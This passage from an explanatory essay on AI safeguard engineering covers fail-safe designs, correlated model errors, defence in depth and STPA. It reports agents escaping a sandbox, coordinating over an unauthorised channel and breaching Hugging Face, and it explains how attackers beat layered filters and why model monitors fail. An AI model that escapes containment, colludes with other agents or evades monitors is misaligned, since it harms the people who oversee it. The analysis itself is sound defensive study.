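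Designers could follow Sandia's advice to place the two links together. For example, the service that enforces the boundary could also hold the only key that renews the credential, and lose that key whenever it crashed or somebody changed its program. An attack that damaged the boundary would then also disable the agent. But an agent might find a flaw that let it through the boundary without crashing the service or changing its program.

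### Copied weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. These are stored in files, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. This weakens the third test. A melted capacitor permanently disables the weapon it is in, but deleting a model from one data centre doesn't affect copies elsewhere.

Suppose there are 100 copies and each attempt to disable one succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all of them is

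$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

A safeguard that works on 99 out of 100 copies of an AI system may still leave the dangerous ability available in the remaining copy. Someone who steals a copy can also run it without the developer's supervisor, power supply or off switch.

Sandia says that weapon security requires denying adversaries access to the weapon and its internal features. AI developers try to do the same with model weights, but a theft is harder to notice because the original stays in place. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a developer can also copy much of a powerful model's ability without access to its weights, by using it to train a weaker model ("distillation"). The weaker model may be small enough to run on a phone. They therefore consider keeping weights secret a weak protection against grave risks.

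Revoking a credential avoids part of this problem. If a database no longer accepts a password, no copy of the model can use it, however many copies exist. The irreversible step is therefore more secure when it happens at the target.

### Protecting the hazard instead of the AI

The same reasoning favours putting the exclusion region around dangerous equipment, which is also closer to what Sandia did. For example, an AI system might plan experiments and send orders to a laboratory machine that makes DNA from a typed sequence. The laboratory would want to be sure that the machine never makes anything dangerous without permission.

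The chemicals sit in a sealed cabinet behind a valve that a spring holds shut. A small controller opens the valve only when it receives an order and the biosafety officer's signature for that exact order. The officer's signing key is on a card that never connects to the AI system. The valve is also inside the cabinet, and the chemicals spoil on contact with air.

If the AI system sends a dangerous order, by mistake or because a user asked for it, the order has no signature, so the valve stays shut. If the system alters an order after the officer has approved it, the signature no longer matches and the valve also stays shut. If the power fails, the spring holds the valve shut. If somebody forces the cabinet open to bypass the valve, air gets in and ruins the chemicals.

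This design does well on the tests. The spring and the air are passive, every order has to pass through the valve, and spoiled chemicals do not recover. There is also a physical reason for the weak link to act first, because nobody can reach the valve without letting air in. Engineers would still have to measure how long the chemicals take to spoil and how long it takes to bypass the valve. If spoiling took an hour and a bypass took ten minutes, the weak link would act too late.

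The weaknesses are mostly outside the cabinet. The officer may approve a dangerous order because the AI system's explanation is convincing or because she doesn't recognise the sequence. The controller may have a software flaw, although a program that accepts one kind of message is much easier to check than a language model. The officer would also need nearly seven hours to review 40 orders at ten minutes each. The laboratory could let her approve a list of routine sequences in advance, but safety would then depend on which sequences are on the list.

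Locking only some machines protects much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If 990 out of 1,000 machines have the lock, someone who wants a dangerous sequence will look for one of the other ten. A confused AI system in one laboratory is not searching for an unlocked machine elsewhere, so if accidents are equally likely at every machine, locking 99% of the machines protects against about 99% of the accidents.

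Protecting the hazard has a large advantage over protecting the AI system. The valve works the same way whether the order comes from the laboratory's own model, a stolen copy, a distilled one or a person. Engineers already know a good deal about valves, and they do not need to understand the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if AI systems pose as large a biological or chemical risk as some people claim, having testers attack the models is far from enough. They mention controlling access to precursors (the ingredients of a weapon), developing antidotes and making likely targets harder to attack.

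But a developer has one model to protect, while the hazards belong to thousands of owners, many of whom have little money and no connection with AI. Hugging Face was one of those owners, and its defences also failed to keep the agents out, though they did detect and contain the attack. SC Media reports that the agents got in using stolen credentials and unknown flaws in its systems. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that similar abilities could become widely accessible within months through open models, which have no built-in restrictions, and that defenders need to strengthen their systems now. If he is right, the hazards will need protection however well the leading companies contain their own models.

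Governments protect nuclear weapons themselves in this way. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises. The commentary argues that this matters less than it seems, because no government is likely to give an AI system the authority to launch. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch.

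A law is weaker than a spring-loaded valve because, as the commentary concedes, a government can change or ignore it. An AI system's ability to influence the people who hold the authority is a more serious problem, since an order from a deceived president would still be genuine. AI Frontiers notes that leaders of nuclear powers have already reacted to AI-generated images online, and that new weapons may cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

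### Harms with no single point to guard

Persuasion can also do harm without reaching any dangerous equipment. Suppose a political group uses a language model to write 10,000 different messages, each for a particular voter. Each message may be legal and even accurate, and any harm would come from their combined effect on an election. No valve or password stands between the messages and that effect. If one developer refused, the group could also use another developer's model or hire people to write the messages.

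A filter on the model's output does not solve this, because it has no information about how people will use the text. Bloomfield and Rushby give a simpler example in which someone asks a model to rewrite a passage. The person may be a foreign student improving her English or a cheat disguising plagiarism. They think it "next to impossible" for a general-purpose tool to build an accurate picture of its situation without information about how people might use it.

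Bloomfield and Rushby's approach begins to fail with general-purpose models. Simple guards work for the unmanned aircraft because engineers know what it must not do and can measure whether it is doing it. For a general-purpose model, this isn't true until somebody builds an application around it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask developers to provide connections through which application builders can attach their own guards. They expect only weak assurance from guards that apply general rules, such as ethical principles.

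A guard that looks for malfunctions may also miss some harms. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe that an AI system's capabilities can cause harm even when it works properly. One example is a model that helps a criminal find weaknesses in a computer network. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer engineering "safe use of AI" to making the AI itself safe, and they want governments to require external monitoring, separation between components and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

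They consider guarding infeasible for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. A guard has to compare the AI system's actions with some model of the world, and such a system might understand the world in terms that people cannot translate into their own. Protection would then have to come from outside, and their 2025 paper gives "coordinated destructive resistance" as an example. They do not regard this as urgent. They think such systems are a long way off and that people could outwit one by acting together, because only humans can form a team with shared goals and plans.

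The July breach makes that last reassurance less convincing. OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and Horatau writes that they used it to coordinate. This may fall well short of human teamwork, since all the agents came from one company and were taking the same kind of test. But the people defending Hugging Face were already facing a group of agents that worked together, without knowing whose they were.

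## Can the reliability of separate AI safeguards be multiplied together?

Every safeguard in the previous section can fail, so a developer will usually want several. If a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 1 dangerous action in 1,000, they will both miss the same action one time in a million only if their failures are independent. Sandia's engineers multiplied failure rates, but they first worked hard to make the failures independent. Brewer warns that people are tempted to rely on independence without enough technical evidence.

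### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose that a share $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats both at once, such as a kind of attack that neither the monitor nor the reviewer has seen before. The other failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.001$, the results are:

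| Share of failures from a common cause | Both safeguards fail | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | The same |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | About 50 times as often |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | About 200 times as often |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as often |

At 5%, the shared cause accounts for nearly all the joint failures. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce them by less than 2%.

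### Separately written programs

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. In "N-version programming", several versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

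Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

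Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, whereas the published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student's program handled only one of these cases. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because each shared fault Knight and Leveson had examined occurred in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of system also made several of the common mistakes.

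Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application and had not shown that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the experiment.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a useful improvement,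 especially when extra programs are easy to produce. But with independent failures, the average would have fallen below one.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought the specification did not cause the shared failures in their experiment. In each experiment, though, every programmer worked on the same problem, and some parts of it were probably hard for everyone.

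AI safeguards may have a similar weakness if they all depend on one company's definition of what is dangerous. If that definition omits some kind of harm, the model's training, the output filter and the human reviewer may all let it through.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a developer can't rely on a second company's model to catch the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

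Buyers may not be able to tell what two models have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The later paper *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found the same pattern on questions about Colombian law. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

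In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

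Hossain and colleagues estimate that $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$ provide as much evidence as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this measure, the three leading models are worth 1.4 judges. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges out of five weaker models by giving each model two kinds of prompt. With an average correlation of 0.21, those ten judges are worth about 3.5. As $n$ grows, the value approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited number of these weaker judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar estimate for another panel. Better ways of combining its votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and truly independent judges.

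The same correlation can be applied to a pair of safeguards. If each fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.56$, both safeguards would fail in about 1 in 1,800 cases, so the second would catch less than half of what the first missed. This is only an illustration, because the judges were wrong in 7 to 9% of cases and nobody knows whether much rarer failures would be as strongly correlated.

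Models' errors may be even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

Likely causes of correlated errors include training on the same data, similar methods of refining models after initial training, and shared blind spots, but nobody has established how much each contributes. Hossain and colleagues found that three Google models were no more alike in their errors than leading models from different companies. They also found that applying one common refinement method to weaker models slightly reduced the correlation. A developer therefore can't make errors independent just by removing one known cause.

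### A model supervising a similar model

Many developers use one language model to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models and found that their mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also asked nine models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

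A model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when it judges another model's work. A model may also be biased when it checks its own work, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action differently when it appears to be their own, most of all when it involves incorrect code or harm.

Most of this evidence concerns exam questions and comparisons of written answers. Spotting a deleted database is easier, so a monitor may catch another copy of the same model doing something obviously wrong. A similar model may therefore still be worth using as a supervisor, but a developer has little reason to multiply its failure rate by that of the model it supervises.

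Adding less similar models can make a panel's errors more independent but also reduce its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and weaker ones. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. A different kind of safeguard may be a better choice. A bank's computer that checks a digital signature does not interpret language, so it is unlikely to share a language model's misunderstandings.

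### When somebody chooses the inputs

An average failure rate can be misleading even when the safeguards share no fault, because some inputs are harder for all of them. Suppose 1% of harmful requests are in an unusual dialect. Two filters each miss a tenth of these, independently of each other, and block all other harmful requests. Each filter's average miss rate is then 0.1%, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint miss rate of one in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000.

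Suppose 1% of harmful requests are written in a dialect that two filters handle poorly. Each filter independently misses 10% of those requests and catches all the others, so it misses 1 harmful request in 1,000 overall. Both filters miss 1% × 10% × 10% of harmful requests, or 1 in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives one in a million. An attacker who knows about the dialect will use it every time and get through about once in 100 attempts, which is 10,000 times the multiplied figure.

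In general, if each filter misses input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$, the average probability that both miss it is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

Multiplication gives only the first term, which is the full answer only if every input is equally hard. An attacker can look for the inputs where $\theta$ is largest rather than accept the average.

The attacker can also defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose there are three independent filters, each of which lets through 1 rewording in 100. An attacker trying rewordings at random would need about a million attempts to get past all three. But if the refusal messages reveal which filter blocked the request, the attacker can keep whatever worked on the first filter and start on the second. If the changes don't interfere with one another, about 300 attempts are enough. Giving the same refusal message for every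 filter makes this harder.

The agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 also searched for a way out, so the problem is not limited to human attackers.

### Layers of defence

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. It begins with the Goldsboro accident and lists ENDS alongside layered approaches from aviation, chemical plants and biosecurity.

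The Goldsboro bomb had four safety mechanisms, and a modern weapon has three safety subsystems. Sandia's engineers relied on better separation and more predictable parts rather than on more safeguards. This history supports a slightly different lesson from the one Ee and colleagues draw, since they take Goldsboro as a warning against relying on a single layer or even a handful. They do ask for the measures to be independent, but that is much harder than adding more of them.

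According to their report, developers can look for missing layers by listing the safety functions an organisation must perform, the stages of a model's development, or the methods attackers use. The third list is meant for deliberate misuse. Ee and colleagues compared the voluntary promises leading companies made in July 2023 with the first two lists and found gaps, including monitoring after release and responding to incidents.

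Companies have since described many more layers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others to construct a typical set of safeguards for coding agents inside an AI company. The set includes restrictions on access to model weights, sandboxes for at least some agents, automated monitoring, and human audits of a minority of cases. People usually review the agent's code before it goes into use and approve any command not on a list of permitted commands. Carlucci and colleagues had to assume some details, so the set may not exactly match any company's safeguards.

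All these layers depend on the same policies. Carlucci and colleagues describe how pressure to work faster could weaken all the layers at once over several months, as managers grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and leave the same number of reviewers to check more code. If four independent safeguards each miss 1 problem in 10, all four miss 1 in 10,000. If each starts to miss 2 in 10, all four miss 16 in 10,000, so doubling each safeguard's miss rate makes the combined rate 16 times as high.

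### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, has a more basic objection to such calculations. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that nobody can compute it from the reliability of the parts. An accident can happen even when every part works as intended.

The safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues studied provide an example. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that examines an agent's work after a session ends. Such a monitor could detect every dangerous change but report each one 30 minutes later, after a reviewer has approved the change and put it into use. Its detection rate would be perfect, so no calculation based on that rate would reveal the problem.

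Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains in four stages:

1. Analysts decide which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short.
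4. They work out how each dangerous case could arise.

In the third stage, analysts examine an order to shut down an AI agent and identify the risk that the shutdown comes too late. In the fourth, they work out why that might happen. Mylius suggests that the safety team might notice the danger at once but lack the authority to interrupt an important research project. A fault tree that covered only broken equipment would miss this cause.

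In response to the complaint that STPA takes too much work, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have led to fixes preventing at least four major incidents. The trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to their typical AI company. They found that public documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but no one who can restrict it. They also noted that reviewers often read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code, which may lead them to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

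These dangers are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs in practice. They worked from public documents and acknowledge that other analysts might produce a different list. One of their methods also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent deliberately evading its monitor.

### What component numbers are still good for

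Analysts can use STPA to identify a dangerous delay, but not to estimate how often it will cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues give no probabilities and do not rank their findings, because they had no operating records and did not want to seem more precise than they could be. A company with a limited budget still has to decide what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues recommend using system analysis alongside tests of the model.

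Component tests also put an upper limit on how often two safeguards fail together, even if their failures are not independent. If either safeguard alone is enough to stop a particular harm, the pair cannot fail more often than the better one. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times therefore fail together at most once in 1,000 times under the same conditions. A developer who wants to claim one in a million needs further evidence that the two fail together that rarely.

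That evidence may be easier to get for AI than for weapons. Sandia's engineers could not collect 3,000 crashes in which one strong link had already failed, but an AI developer can save 3,000 harmful requests that got past the first filter and run them through the second. If the second filter blocks them all, the $3/n$ rule puts its failure rate on such requests below about 1 in 1,000. If it misses 150, the two filters together miss about 5 harmful requests in 100,000.

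Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend checking panels of judges for shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. The result applies only to the kinds of requests in the collection, and an attacker may find others. The developer also needs to repeat the test after replacing the model, because a monitor adjusted to the old model's behaviour may miss what the new one does.
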